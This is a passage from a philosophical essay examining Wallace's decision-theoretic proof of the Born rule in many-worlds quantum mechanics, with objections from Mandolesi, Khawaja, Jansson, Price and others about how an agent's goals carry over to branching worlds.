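To deal with unequal weights, Wallace compares two games called C and D. In C, the agent measures the spin from the earlier bet and receives a reward for the heavier result, down. In D, it measures a system with three equally weighted results, which we can call a, b and c, and receives the same reward for a and for b:

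C: √(2/3) |down⟩ |reward⟩ + √(1/3) |up⟩ |no reward⟩

D: √(1/3) |a⟩ |reward⟩ + √(1/3) |b⟩ |reward⟩ + √(1/3) |c⟩ |no reward⟩

If the agent counted branches, D would look better, because two of its three branches contain the reward, compared with one of two in C. But branching availability allows the rewarded successor in C to perform a further measurement that has nothing to do with the reward. This splits its branch into two equal parts, x and y:

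C with extra branching: √(1/3) |x⟩ |reward⟩ + √(1/3) |y⟩ |reward⟩ + √(1/3) |up⟩ |no reward⟩

Both parts still contain the reward, so by branching indifference the successor is indifferent to the extra measurement. By diachronic consistency, the agent is then indifferent between C and C with the extra branching. C with the extra branching has the same form as D, with two rewarded branches and one unrewarded branch, each of weight 1/3. The successors can erase the remaining labels, and the axioms used for A and B then imply that the agent is indifferent between C and D.

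This result shows that, if the axioms hold, the agent can care only about the total weight of the branches that contain the reward, not how many there are. It doesn't yet assign a number to either game.

### The lemmas

The equivalence lemma generalizes this to all acts. If two acts give each reward the same weight, the agent is indifferent between them. For fractional weights, we could split every branch into equal parts, as in C and D. Wallace's formal proof uses a method that also works for irrational weights.

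Suppose that one act gives a reward in two branches of weight 1/2 and 1/6, and another gives it in two branches of weight 1/3 each, for a total of 2/3 in both cases. The first act's branches are in the ratio 3 to 1, and the second act's are equal. Splitting each of the second act's branches in the ratio 3 to 1 gives two parts of 1/4 and two of 1/12. Splitting each of the first act's branches in half gives the same four parts, so the parts match one to one. This method works for any two ways of dividing the same total, because branching availability covers splits in any positive proportions. Once the agent has matched the parts for every reward, the proof continues as it did for A and B, with erasure, branching indifference, diachronic consistency, state supervenience and ordering.

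Mandolesi (2015), in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, considers this lemma the main ingredient of the proof. The lemma lets the agent describe a bet by listing the weight of each reward, just as someone in a single-outcome world can describe a lottery by listing the probability of each prize. It also implies measurement neutrality, because if two devices measure the same thing and pay the same reward for each result, any given reward has the same weight with either device.

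According to the nullity lemma, the agent is indifferent to what happens in a set of branches only if their total weight is zero. Suppose it didn't care about some branches with a total weight of 0.3. By the equivalence lemma, together with reward availability and diachronic consistency, it wouldn't care about any other set of weight 0.3 either. It would then be indifferent to any part of such a set, including a branch of weight 1/4. But branching availability allows the agent to split its whole future into four branches of weight 1/4. It would care about none of them, so it would be indifferent between all rewards, which contradicts the proof's assumption that it prefers at least one reward to another. Conversely, changing what would happen in branches of weight zero doesn't change the physical state, so by state supervenience the agent is indifferent to such a change.

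Mandolesi found a gap in this argument. Wallace treats it as obvious that an agent that doesn't care about either of two sets of branches doesn't care about both together. In ordinary decision theory one can prove this by combining two acts into a third, but two unitary transformations don't always combine into another. Mandolesi suggests defining a branch as mattering to the agent whenever its weight is above zero, and using this definition in diachronic consistency. The proof then works, but it now assumes that an agent must not ignore a branch because its weight is tiny.

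The dominance lemma concerns acts that lead only to a better reward or a worse one. Of two such acts, the agent must prefer the one that gives the better reward more weight. Suppose that the rewards are 9 and 0, and that 9 has weight 4/9 in one act and 1/3 in the other. By branching availability, the agent can split its future into three branches with weights 1/3, 1/9 and 5/9. By reward availability, it can then follow either of two plans:

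| Branch weight | First plan | Second plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 9 | 9 |
| 1/9 | 9 | 0 |
| 5/9 | 0 | 0 |

The successors in the first and last branches are indifferent between the plans, and the successor in the middle branch prefers the first. The nullity lemma implies that the middle branch matters to the agent, so diachronic consistency requires the agent to prefer the first plan. The equivalence lemma extends this preference to any other acts with these weights.

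### The Born rule theorem and the choice between R and S

The dominance lemma already rules out an agent that treats up and down as equally likely despite their weights. Such an agent would be indifferent between receiving 9 on up and receiving 9 on down, but the lemma requires it to prefer receiving 9 on down, which has twice the weight.

To compare R with S, the agent also has to place the reward 4 on a scale between 0 and 9. Wallace does this the way decision theorists usually do, but with branch weights in place of chances. Let the worst reward have utility 0 and the best have utility 1. The utility of any reward in between is the weight u at which the agent is indifferent between getting that reward in every branch and getting the best reward in branches of total weight u and the worst elsewhere. On the scale used for the bets, 4 lies 4/9 of the way from 0 to 9, so the agent finds S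 as good as an act that gives 9 a weight of 4/9 and 0 the rest. R gives 9 a weight of only 1/3, so by the dominance lemma and ordering, the agent must choose S.

The continuity axioms guarantee that such a weight exists. Without them, an agent could find 4 better than 0 but worse than any act that gives 9 a positive weight, however small. Solution continuity rules this out because a small enough change in the weight cannot reverse a strict preference. Mandolesi points out that problem continuity is also needed, to ensure that acts with slightly different weights are available close to the original one.

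The last part of the proof reduces every bet to an act with only the best and worst rewards. Take a bet that pays 9, 4 and 0 in three branches of weight 1/3. The successor that receives 4 would be equally happy to exchange it for an act that gives 9 in 4/9 of its branch and 0 in the remainder. By diachronic consistency, the agent is indifferent to this exchange. Afterwards 9 has a total weight of

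1/3 + 1/3 × 4/9 = 13/27

This is slightly more than 4/9, so the agent prefers the bet to S. The number 13/27 is also the bet's expected utility, with weights in place of probabilities. The Born rule theorem states this in general. If the axioms hold, there is a utility function u such that the agent prefers act U to act V exactly when

w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …

is greater for U than for V, where w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights that the act gives to the rewards. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

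An agent that follows the Born rule also satisfies the axioms. Wallace shows that the axioms are consistent with a small model that has two rewards, in which the agent always prefers the act that gives the better reward more weight. Mandolesi thinks the proof is mostly correct and its flaws can probably be repaired. One axiom, microstate indifference, is unnecessary because the ranking of rewards follows from the equivalence lemma.

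### What this gives a self-referring goal

Diachronic consistency gives a goal such as "I get the prize" a meaning after branching. Each successor judges plans by its own use of "I", and so wants the prize in its own branch. The agent doesn't have to decide which successor "I" referred to before the branching. It only has to respect the successors' preferences when they agree, and the other axioms determine what it does when they conflict.

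The argument gives a fixed exchange rate between successors' utilities. In the spin measurement, one unit of utility for the down-successor is worth two for the up-successor. Changing from S to R would give the up-successor 5 more and the down-successor 4 less. The gain would have to be more than 8 to outweigh this loss, so the agent would take R only if it gave the up-successor more than 12. The rate doesn't depend on the agent's feelings about its successors. It also stays the same if either of them branches again, because the weights of the later branches add up to the weight of the branch they came from.

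Under the theorem, the agent still decides how good each reward is. Like the traveller choosing a holiday, it may rate the rewards differently when it sets its utilities using weights instead of chances. If it finds 4 in every branch only as good as 9 in branches of weight 0.3, it can take R without violating any axiom. If it strongly dislikes leaving a successor with nothing, it can lower the utility of nothing relative to the other rewards, which makes S more attractive. Its old choices are certain to carry over only if its utilities stay the same.

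Rewards don't have to be selfish either. A reward can include anything the agent cares about, such as other people's health, as long as a single branch contains it. This excludes the plural wish that David Lewis attributed to people about to split, which one survivor may be enough to satisfy. An agent that only wanted at least one successor to win would be indifferent between a prize with weight 1/3 and one with weight 2/3, which the dominance lemma forbids.

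### What the symmetry shows

Wallace regards symmetry as the core of the argument. People have used symmetry to assign probabilities to dice since the seventeenth century, because they have no reason to expect one face of a fair die more than another. But a real die lands on one face, so something about the throw must break the symmetry, and deriving probabilities then requires an assumption about how throws are distributed. In the many-worlds model every result occurs, so nothing has to break the symmetry between branches of equal weight.

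The argument for indifference between A and B therefore does not work for every agent. The de Broglie–Bohm theory, in which each measurement has a single outcome, adds definite particle positions to the quantum state, and these positions determine the result. A followed by erasure and B followed by erasure could produce the same quantum state but leave the particles in different places. An agent that suspected the particles would produce up would have good reason to prefer A. *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle* (2020) likewise treats the absence of such hidden variables as essential to Deutsch's derivation.

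If Wallace's axioms are acceptable, an agent that comes to believe in branching can derive the rule that branch weights should guide its bets. Believers in irreducible chances have to postulate the corresponding rule for chances, because ordinary decision theory doesn't imply it. For example, ordinary decision theory allows an agent to give heads a probability of 99/100 on an apparently fair coin.

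The conclusion of the symmetry argument is only that the agent must be indifferent between two acts. The successors are not indifferent, since the one that sees up gets the reward after A but not after B. The symmetry also doesn't select either of them as the person the agent will become. Adlam and Barandes's comparison with a dartboard at which nobody throws doesn't undermine the theorem, because the theorem makes no prediction about a single result. But the comparison does count against treating the weights as probabilities merely because the theorem holds.

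Mandolesi makes a similar point with a teacher who gives one test more weight than another in the final grade without thinking that it is more likely to happen. On the fission reading, the agent can accept the whole theorem and treat the weights in the same way, as a caring measure. Deutsch holds instead that the Born rule means only that a rational agent will decide as if the rule were true. He adds that this agent, if asked whether random processes occur, would answer no.

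## Do the axioms constrain reasoning or what an agent may want?

The Born rule theorem applies only to an agent that accepts Wallace's axioms. An agent that violates a principle of reasoning is pursuing its goals badly, whatever they are. A principle that forbids some goals outright is harder to defend, because an agent with one of those goals can simply reject the principle. The philosopher Tim Maudlin has suggested in seminars that very few principles of reasoning are needed, because the many-worlds model is deterministic. An agent knows what each act will bring about and needs only a transitive ranking of the results. Wallace replies that even an agent without uncertainty has to carry out plans over time, has to value the same situation equally under different descriptions, and can follow only physically possible strategies. Each rationality axiom is supposed to express one of these requirements.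 In a second paper on the proof, Mandolesi calls the axioms "preference axioms" instead, because the word "rationality" makes it too easy to dismiss a counterexample as irrational merely for violating them.

### Rewards inside a single branch

Before applying any axiom, Wallace assumes that the agent compares acts by the rewards its successors receive, each within one branch. Schwarz objects in *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics* that people value much more than this. Decision theorists in the tradition of Leonard Savage assign utilities to consequences, such as receiving 10 euros, while Richard Jeffrey assigned them to entire ways the world might be. Schwarz prefers Jeffrey's approach because someone can also want to have learnt Latin as a child, or want there to be trees in two hundred years.

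Two problems follow for quantum bets. First, an agent chooses between physical processes, and two processes that pay the same for each result may differ in how much carbon dioxide they produce, or in whether they kill the agent's family. Second, how much the agent values a bet now may depend on more than how much its successors will value their payoffs. The agent might prefer the money to go to low-weight branches, or care about branches in which it has no successors.

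In a comment on the essay, a reader named Alastair answers the first problem. On this reading, Wallace's rewards already include everything after the bet that the agent cares about, so the emissions and the deaths are part of the reward. The rewards exclude only events that leave no trace. If a game kills the agent's family, tosses a coin, and then restores the family and wipes everyone's memory, the agent must value it the same as the coin toss alone. That is a demanding requirement for an agent that wants nobody to suffer, because suffering that nobody remembers still happened.

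A broader definition of rewards also makes the proof harder to carry out. If a payoff includes everything the agent cares about, and the agent cares about other branches, then each payoff describes an entire branching universe. Schwarz points out that different acts can then no longer deliver the same payoff, as the proof requires them to. Mandolesi finds that Wallace uses "reward" in two senses. Wallace argues that every reward is available because people can always be given envelopes of cash, but to show that the agent cares only about rewards, he lets the term cover anything that affects the agent's preferences. Cash can't give an agent everything it might want. For instance, an agent might want to win its prize in a fair draw, and a rigged draw can't provide that.

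The restriction hardly affects a goal like "I get the prize", because each successor either has the prize in its own branch or doesn't. But it excludes goals that concern the branches taken together, such as wanting a language to survive in at least one of them. An agent can have such a goal without reasoning badly, but the theorem doesn't apply to that agent.

### Caring about the number of successors

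Branching indifference requires the agent not to care whether its successors split further, as long as their rewards stay the same. Wallace (2005), in *Three kinds of branching universe*, concedes that it doesn't seem unreasonable to want as many successors as possible. (Wallace never published this paper and warns readers not to assume that he still endorses it.) He objects on practical grounds that nobody could act on this wish. The agent would have to track every radioactive decay that causes branching, although these events have no detectable effect on the agent. It would also have to estimate how much branching each choice would cause over the entire future of the universe. Wallace compares the agent to someone who wants to date a person with a prime number of atoms in their body. The dater can do nothing to make success more likely, so other preferences will determine whom they date.

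An agent can have a wish that it cannot act on, so this objection doesn't show that the wish is irrational. Wallace's better argument is that an agent has no definite number of successors. An agent that counts branches will therefore choose between bets according to how the measurement is described. For example, bet R pays 9 for up and nothing for down, while bet S pays 4 either way. The agent prefers R if the description has one branch for each result, because R is then worth 4.5, but prefers S if it has three down-branches for every up-branch, because R is then worth only 2.25.

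Even if the agent kept to one description, it would come into conflict with its successors. Suppose it takes R and counts one branch for each result. If the up-successor then makes another measurement with two results, two of the three branches contain the 9, and R is worth 6. The up-successor gains nothing from this measurement and has no reason to make it, but the agent would have paid beforehand to have it made. Wallace uses a case like this to show that branch counting cannot satisfy both branching indifference and diachronic consistency.

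The wish for many successors therefore also leads to an ontological crisis, because the new world model has no such quantity as the number of successors. On this view, branching indifference follows from the ontology and is not a rule of reasoning or a ban on a kind of goal.

Mandolesi isn't persuaded, because the failure of simple counting doesn't show that every measure sensitive to branching must fail. An agent could average the number of branches over the descriptions fine enough to separate macroscopically different states but coarse enough to avoid interference. It could count only branches large enough to resist interference, or settle for a fairly stable ratio between two groups of branches. Mandolesi offers these only as rough ideas, to show that the agent shouldn't dismiss such a measure in advance. That may be right, but an agent can't use a measure that nobody has defined to choose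 between R and S.

Mandolesi's other complaint is harder to answer. The proof also uses branching indifference when the successors erase their records of the result. An agent may not care whether the electron's spin was up and still object to having its memory of the bet wiped. Wallace says the agent is indifferent to erasure by construction, but that is an assumption about what the agent wants.

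### Khawaja's defence of counting

In *Conquering Mount Everett*, Khawaja defends a version of branch counting that doesn't contradict itself as time passes. Under this rule, Indexed Branch-Counting, observers should divide their confidence equally among the branches that exist when they observe the result. Later branching makes no difference, because by then they know the result.

Suppose an observer closes their eyes while a device measures the spin. If they open them immediately, there is one branch for each result, and their probability for spin-up before looking should be 1/2. If they keep them closed while the down-branch undergoes another measurement with three results, there are four branches, and the probability should be 1/4. For payoffs other than accurate beliefs, Khawaja suggests counting branches when the observer's successors receive and use the payoff. R would therefore be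 worth 4.5 if it paid out before the extra measurement and 2.25 if it paid out afterwards, even though that measurement happens only in the branch where R pays nothing. Khawaja accepts this kind of result because confidence about one's own location, unlike an objective chance, can depend on when one looks.

One argument for the rule is that it makes the successors' beliefs as accurate as possible. A standard measure of inaccuracy is the squared difference between someone's confidence in a claim and the truth, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. With one up-branch and three down-branches, a shared confidence of c in "I see up" gives a total inaccuracy of

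(1 − c)² + 3c²

This is smallest at c = 1/4, where it equals 0.75, compared with about 0.78 at the Born value of 1/3. Khawaja asks why an agent that already knows which beliefs will be most accurate overall should follow axioms that recommend different ones.

The sum treats each successor's error as equally important. If it multiplied each error by the weight of its branch, the best value would be 1/3, so the argument depends on whether weight should matter. Khawaja makes a strong case that it shouldn't. A successor in a low-weight branch has the same kind of brain as one in a high-weight branch and feels pain just as intensely. If low weight made pain duller, observers could notice when they branched. Vaidman calls weight a branch's "measure of existence", but Khawaja replies that the measure describes how branches can interfere and gives no reason to care less about the people in low-weight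 branches.

This shows that caring by weight is a substantive attitude towards one's successors, as Greaves had already accepted, but not that one should care by number. Khawaja also appeals to exchangeability, the principle that the order of a given set of results shouldn't affect their probability. Applied to branches, it makes every assignment of observers to branches equally likely, so each observer has the same chance of being in any branch. But this treats swapping two observers between branches of different weight as a mere reordering, which a defender of the Born rule would deny.

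Khawaja also answers the objection that branches have no number. The laws of thermodynamics may be vague because they refer to a past state of "low entropy", and the chances based on them may be vague too, but people still use them. An agent could likewise adopt a range of probabilities, one for each acceptable way of drawing the boundaries between branches. Or one could say that each way of drawing them yields a definite rule, and that whatever holds on all of them is simply true. Khawaja thinks that on all of them, agents shouldn't generally follow the Born rule, because the number of branches doesn't vary with the amplitudes.

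These replies show that vagueness doesn't make counting meaningless, but they leave the agent with little guidance. If up's share ranges from 1/4 to 1/2, R is worth between 2.25 and 4.5. S is worth 4, so the agent neither prefers one bet to the other nor is indifferent between them. The range could be much wider, since finer descriptions need not bring the ratio closer to a fixed value. An agent with imprecise probabilities violates the ordering axiom. Some philosophers would allow this, but the agent still has to choose a bet.

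### Agreeing with one's successors

Diachronic consistency requires the agent to go along with its successors' preferences between plans whenever those preferences don't conflict. The philosopher David Albert proposed the "fatness rule", which violates this requirement, as a joke with a serious purpose. An agent that follows the rule multiplies each branch's weight by its successor's mass in kilograms, on the grounds that there is more of the agent where it is fatter. If the up-successor weighs 120 kilograms and the down-successor 60, both products for the spin measurement are 40 (1/3 × 120 and 2/3 × 60). R is then worth 4.5, and the agent takes it.

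Wallace objects that this agent will be in conflict with its successors. Once it has chosen R, it wants the winner to gain weight and the loser to diet, although neither successor cares about being fat or thin. It even has a reason to hire minders to enforce this. People sometimes restrain their future selves, for example by asking a friend not to let them order a third glass of wine, but they generally agree with those future selves. Albert's agent would lack that general agreement, since by Wallace's rough count it splits trillions of times a second.

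Wallace thinks an agent that accepts such a conflict has stopped seeing its successors as the same person. He compares this to making a copy of oneself, sending it to do a dangerous job and taking steps to stop it from shirking. This may be callous, but Wallace doesn't think it irrational if it happens only once.

For a selfish agent, however, the argument assumes part of what it needs to show. The agent wanted the prize for itself and then learned that it would have several successors. Whether it should adopt all their goals depends on what wanting something for itself now means. Wallace answers that each successor is related to the agent as any future self would be. An agent could accept this view of personal identity and still care more about some successors than others. If the axiom rules out that preference, it needs some justification other than that the agent is treating a successor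 as a stranger.

The practical argument about constant conflict doesn't depend on personal identity, but it supports a weaker requirement than the axiom. An agent can avoid conflict if its successors keep its original goal, including its concern for the other branches. The down-successor would then diet willingly, because the sum it cares about also includes the up-successor's winnings. This agent could carry out its plans, though it would care about more than the rewards in its own branch.

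Mandolesi finds that the axiom also assumes independence between branches, which is different from consistency over time. For example, an agent may be offered bets on a spin measurement with equal weights for up and down. The first bet pays $1,000 for up and costs $100 for down, and the agent prefers it to doing nothing. The second pays $1,000 for up and nothing for down. Diachronic consistency implies that the agent should improve the second bet by letting the down-successor take the first. The agent's successors then gain $1,000 in some branches and lose $100 in others, whereas none would have lost money under the second bet alone.

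This is an improvement for an agent that follows the Born rule, because the weight of the $1,000 branches rises from 1/2 to 3/4. But an agent might think that it already had successors with $1,000 and that adding more achieves nothing. Mandolesi argues that the axiom forces the agent to believe that groups of branches have sizes before the theorem has shown what those sizes are. Wallace can reply that the down-successor will want to take the extra bet, which is true if the down-successor cares only about its own branch. The axiom therefore again depends on what the successors want.

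### Past evidence and identical final states

Under state supervenience, preferences depend only on the final physical states that acts produce. This rules out preferring an act under one description and rejecting the same act under another, which is plainly confused. But it also requires two agents with different pasts to have the same preferences if they could reach the same final states.

Jansson, in *Everettian Quantum Mechanics and Physical Probability*, argues that their pasts may matter. She first imagines Cyra, who bets on a coin whose chance of landing heads depends only on how the coin is set up. If Cyra has seen 900 heads in 1,000 tosses, she bets on heads. Had she seen 100 heads with the same set-up, she would have bet on tails. Cyra knows that the chance is the same in both cases, but she doesn't know what it is, so her bets can reasonably depend on the evidence.

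Everley, Jansson's second character, believes the many-worlds model and knows every branch's weight. Nobody has told her that weights should guide her bets, since the theorem is supposed to prove this. Suppose she has measured 1,000 spins with weight 1/3 on up and has seen up 600 times. If she lets this record guide her, R is worth 5.4 to her and she takes it, whereas she would have taken S if she had seen up about 333 times. Her successors could bring about the same final states from either past by erasing the records, so the axiom requires her to make the same choice in both cases. Telling her to ignore her record as a fluke would treat weights as probabilities. Jansson concludes that the axiom either presupposes that weights should guide her bets or lacks support.

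The force of this depends on what Everley takes her record to be evidence for. Cyra is trying to find an unknown chance. Jansson supposes for simplicity that Everley has a single future and doesn't know which one it is, but regards this as inessential. The supposition seems important, because it lets Everley use past frequencies to estimate what she will see. On the fission reading, she has nothing to estimate, and the numbers in her decision only measure how much she cares about each successor. A run of past ups is a strange reason to care more about a successor who sees up, but Everley wouldn't be reasoning badly if she did. So on the fission reading, the axiom restricts what she may care about.

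*One world is (probably) just as good as many* (Steeger, 2021) defends state supervenience in a way that also works with a single outcome. Wallace had argued that the hidden particle positions in de Broglie–Bohm (pilot-wave) theory prevent its supporters from using the axiom. Steeger replies that chances should guide belief using only information that agents can reliably obtain. Agents learn about quantum systems through decoherence, which reveals the quantum state but not the particles' exact positions. So the chances must depend on the quantum state alone.

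The rest of the argument considers a device that measures a spin with equal amplitudes for up and down. Turning the device upside down swaps the recorded results but leaves the same final quantum state, so the results must have equal chances. Steeger extends this to unequal weights. The argument assumes the ordinary rules of probability. Steeger leaves a pilot-wave version of Wallace's full proof for future work.

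According to Steeger, an agent in a pilot-wave world can never know which result the particles' positions determine. This undermines Wallace's claim that only many worlds can explain probability through symmetry, at least for readings on which a many-worlds agent is also ignorant of its own future. Steeger's axiom is a rule about evidence, requiring agents to base their beliefs on what they can find out. An agent on the fission reading isn't ignorant of anything, so it would need some other reason to care only about final states.

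### Branches of tiny weight

Under the continuity axioms, a small enough change to an act cannot reverse a strict preference. Mandolesi considers an electron prepared with its spin up and a bet that pays $1,000 for up and costs $1,000,000 for down. If the preparation is perfect, taking the bet is better than doing nothing. But no preparation is perfect, so there will be branches of tiny weight in which the result is down. An agent that regards every branch as equally real may refuse the bet, however small that weight is.

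Wallace argues that no physical agent could follow such a preference, because it would have to distinguish a perfect preparation from one with an arbitrarily small error. Mandolesi accepts the premise but concludes that the agent may have no reason to choose anything. Small errors can create branches of every kind, including ones where the agent dies or becomes a king, and if these branches matter regardless of weight, every act leads to nearly the same collection of outcomes. Wallace answers such worries by saying that an agent can always follow the Born rule and so has at least one workable strategy.

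Wallace also concedes that continuity does little in the proof except rule out infinite and infinitesimal utilities. An agent that considers some disaster infinitely bad can still use branch weights, and will reduce the total weight of the branches where it happens before considering anything else. This goal is consistent, though it may be an unattractive one to live by.

Mandolesi's criticism also applies to the branches themselves. Decoherence produces orderly branches only if one can ignore leftover components of tiny weight. Physicists normally ignore them because they are improbable, but treating tiny weight as low probability assumes the Born rule, which Wallace is trying to prove. Wallace suggests that small changes to the state shouldn't drastically change which worlds emerge from it. Mandolesi replies that this assumes the many-worlds theory makes reasonable predictions, which is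 the point in dispute. The circularity is a difficulty for Wallace's proof, but it doesn't support branch counting, which also needs decoherence to supply the branches.

### Why ordinary copying is different

*Three kinds of branching universe* shows how much depends on there being no definite number of branches. In the simplest kind, the world splits into a definite number of copies that have no weights. Since the copies can't differ in weight, the erasure argument for branches of equal weight applies to any two of them, and the agent must give every copy equal importance.

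Suppose the world splits in two when a coin lands, and the heads copy splits again when a second coin lands. Heads on the first toss should get 1/2, since it is one of two copies. But the final state has three copies, two of which descend from heads. A single three-way split could produce the same state, and then heads would get 2/3. Wallace concludes that no consistent policy satisfies all the principles. An agent could avoid the inconsistency by caring about the splitting as such, and in this universe it would be free to do so, because there is a fact about how many copies exist.

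In the second kind of universe, each copy also has a weight, and the weights of later copies must add up to the weight of the copy they came from. This removes the contradiction. If heads and tails have weight 1/2, the three final copies have weights 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, which is a different state from three copies of weight 1/3. But it is still unclear why anyone should care about weights. Wallace imagines a detector that displays the weight of one's own copy on a dial. The reading would make no difference to anything people normally value. The physicist Adrian Kent has raised a similar worry with toy universes that have weights but whose inhabitants have no reason to act on them.

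In the third kind, which includes quantum mechanics, branches have no finest description. Wallace says that this solves both problems, because neither the weight of "my branch" nor the number of successors is then defined. This reply works better for the number of successors than for weights, because a successor who has seen up can still work out that up had a weight of 1/3, and may care as little about that weight as about the reading on the dial.

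Ordinary copying of a person would be like the first kind of universe. Suppose that a machine scans someone, destroys the original and builds four copies. Either one copy gets 9 and the others get nothing, or all four get 4. If the person cares equally about the copies, the first option is worth 2.25, and describing the case in finer detail doesn't change the number of copies. The copying happens once, at a known time, and somebody decides how many copies to make. The copies can also meet and help or harm each other, unlike successors in different branches. Wallace's reasons for indifference to branching therefore don't apply, and the person can reasonably want more copies or fewer.

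The two kinds of splitting can also occur together. Suppose the machine builds three copies if the electron's spin is down and only one if it is up. If Wallace's axioms hold, the whole down-branch gets 2/3 of the agent's concern, however many people it contains. The agent's utility function separately determines how good that branch is, including whether three copies with a prize are better than one.

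## Goals about "the outcome" when every outcome occurs

A villager who wants a drought to end for the neighbours' sake doesn't need to know which successor is "me". But the villager still wants "the outcome" to be rain, and the many-worlds model has more than one outcome.

To see what could replace the phrase, suppose an agent will give its winnings from bet R or bet S to the village. R pays 9 if the spin is up and nothing if it is down, while S pays 4 either way. Up has weight 1/3. The payoffs now measure how well the village does, and the agent wants the outcome for the village to be as good as possible.

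### Five readings of "the outcome"

The agent could mean the outcome in its own branch. Like "my branch", this phrase is clear after the measurement but doesn't pick out either result beforehand unless worlds diverge.

The physicist Sean Carroll shows how much the time of speaking matters in Lit Hub's *If You Existed in Multiple Universes, How Would You Act In This One?*, an excerpt from a 2019 book. Before a spin measurement whose two outcomes have equal weight, a philanthropist offers an experimenter a million dollars if the result is up, in return for one dollar if it is down. Carroll thinks the experimenter should accept. But if the philanthropist arrives after the experimenter has seen down, and demands the dollar because the experimenter's other version is getting the million, the experimenter has no reason to pay.

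The other readings refer to several branches. The agent can rank the bets by their best branches if it wants some branch to have a good outcome, or by their worst if it wants every branch to have one. It can also average the village's welfare over the branches in proportion to weight, or ignore the weights and add up the welfare in every branch.

| Reading | R | S | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker's branch, before the measurement | 9 or 0 | 4 | None without a further rule |
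| Some branch has it (best branch) | 9 | 4 | R |
| Every branch has it (worst branch) | 0 | 4 | S |
| Weighted average | 3 | 4 | S |
| Unweighted total, one branch per result | 9 | 8 | R |
| Unweighted total, one up-branch and three down-branches | 9 | 16 | S |

The agent takes S in the single-outcome model but switches to R if it considers only the best branch, or if it adds up one branch for each result. The last two rows differ only in how they describe the measurement, and neither description is more correct.

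### Goals that every act satisfies

The best-branch reading favours R only because the table leaves out most of what happens. If the agent takes S, there are also branches of tiny weight where the payment system malfunctions and pays 9, or a stranger makes up the difference. Nearly every physically possible result occurs in some branch. A goal that requires a result in only one branch is therefore satisfied whatever the agent does, and gives the agent no reason to choose one act over another. The every-branch reading has the opposite problem. Some branch will contain a disaster whichever bet the agent takes, so the goal is never satisfied.

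Carroll describes a phone app, Universe Splitter, that settles a decision by sending a photon towards a partly silvered mirror in a Swiss laboratory. Even without the app, the better option would almost certainly be chosen in at least one branch, since people occasionally do unlikely things for no good reason. Obeying the app makes this certain and raises the total weight of the branches where the better option is chosen to about one half.

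Evidence raises a similar problem. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) warns that if the mere existence of a low-weight branch counted as strong support for the many-worlds theory, every strange observation would too easily support it. A goal that requires only that an outcome exist in some branch is likewise too easy to satisfy.

Knutzen argues in *Every History* that, on realistic assumptions, every history the laws of nature allow happens somewhere in an infinite universe, so nothing anyone does affects the moral quality of the whole. Knutzen concludes that principles about promoting value must apply to something smaller than the whole. With branching, an agent has another option, because it can change the weights of histories even if it can't change which ones occur. If it takes R instead of S, the weight of the branches where the village gets nothing rises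 from almost zero to about 2/3.

Weight also matters for how careful people should be. The philosopher David Pearce argues that drivers who believe in many worlds should be extremely cautious, to minimize the number of branches in which they injure anyone. Vinding, in *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation May Not Have Significant Ethical Implications*, replies that the aim should be to reduce suffering across all branches, and that extreme caution can increase suffering by making people less effective at preventing harm. A small chance of a terrible accident is equally worth avoiding in a single world, for the same reason. This reply is convincing if suffering counts in proportion to weight, but it doesn't address the view that an injury matters just as much in a branch of tiny weight.

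An agent could also use a standard between "some branch" and "every branch". The physicist Adrian Kent (2009), in *One world versus many*, describes agents that rank their successors from worst off to best off, weighted by branch, and judge a bet by the successor at a fixed percentile. At the median, R is worth 0 and S is worth 4, so the agent takes S. At the 80th percentile, R is worth 9, so it takes R. Such an agent only needs to rank outcomes, not put numbers on them, and it can usually ignore branches with tiny weights. Those branches can still change a weighted average a lot. For example, a branch with a weight of 10⁻²⁵ and a utility of −10³⁰ lowers the average by 100,000.

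However, these agents can be inconsistent over time. In Kent's example, someone earns money for every second spent in a dangerous radiation field. The offer may look good for each successive second but bad for a whole hour. Kent replies that the rule still works for separate decisions, or once the agent has fixed the period it will judge over.

### Price's objection

The philosopher Huw Price (2008) argues in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* that the many-worlds model gives agents something new to care about, the quantum state as a whole. Deutsch and Wallace's rule is one way of ranking whole states, by the weighted average of what happens within their branches. Price objects that rationality can require people to act on their preferences but doesn't determine what those preferences should be. An agent that already ranks whole states differently would be irrational to follow the rule.

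Price doesn't think it would help if agents were uncertain about which branch they would end up in. Suppose someone must make a decision affecting several children, knows how happy each option would make each child, and wants their total happiness to be as high as possible. They then learn that they will be reincarnated as one of the children. They don't need to work out the probability of being any particular child, because they already cared about all of them. Likewise, an agent that cares about the village in every branch doesn't need to know which branch it will be in.

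To show why someone might reject the weighted average, Price imagines losing a leg to a shark. A clinic offers to copy the remaining leg, at an acceptable risk. Then Price learns that the surgeons will copy the whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up legless in another ward. This makes the operation much less attractive, even if the other ward is in a branch of very low weight.

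In the single-outcome model, Price can disregard an unlikely legless patient because that patient will probably never exist. In the many-worlds model, the patient certainly exists and suffers, so defenders of the weighted average need a different reason to discount suffering in a low-weight branch.

The example is less persuasive as a guide to bets, because the surgeons take a leg from one person to give it to another. An agent that chooses R gives up the 4 that the village would have had in the down-branch, but it doesn't use those villagers to produce the 9.

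Price suggests treating such choices as problems of distributive justice, the fair division of goods among people. One principle would set a minimum below which nobody may fall merely to give others a modest benefit. Another would tolerate unequal good luck more readily than unequal bad luck, so an agent might buy a lottery ticket to ensure that one successor wins the jackpot while the rest lose only a small stake. If S gave 2.5 instead of 4, R's weighted average of 3 would be higher, but an agent who set a minimum of 1 would still choose S.

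Another alternative, which Price calls Outcome Egalitarianism, gives every outcome the same kind of claim to consideration, without assigning numbers to those claims. This avoids the problem of counting branches, but it also leaves the agent unable to decide between R and S. If the agent chooses R, the villagers in the down-branch lose 4. If it chooses S, those in the up-branch lose 5, and the agent has no way to compare the two complaints. Price admits that such ideas fall a long way short of a complete policy.

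Wallace replies that an agent can satisfy most of Price's concerns by changing its utilities, treating bad outcomes as much worse than before and good ones as only slightly better. For instance, if the agent values the village's welfare by its square root, R is worth 1/3 × √9 = 1, while a safe payment of 2.5 is worth about 1.58. The agent now prefers the safe payment and still uses the Born weights. But an agent that refuses to accept even a tiny weight of suffering would still violate the continuity axioms.

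### Values that are linear in weight and values that are not

Wallace's reply covers every value that is linear in weight. Such a value has the form

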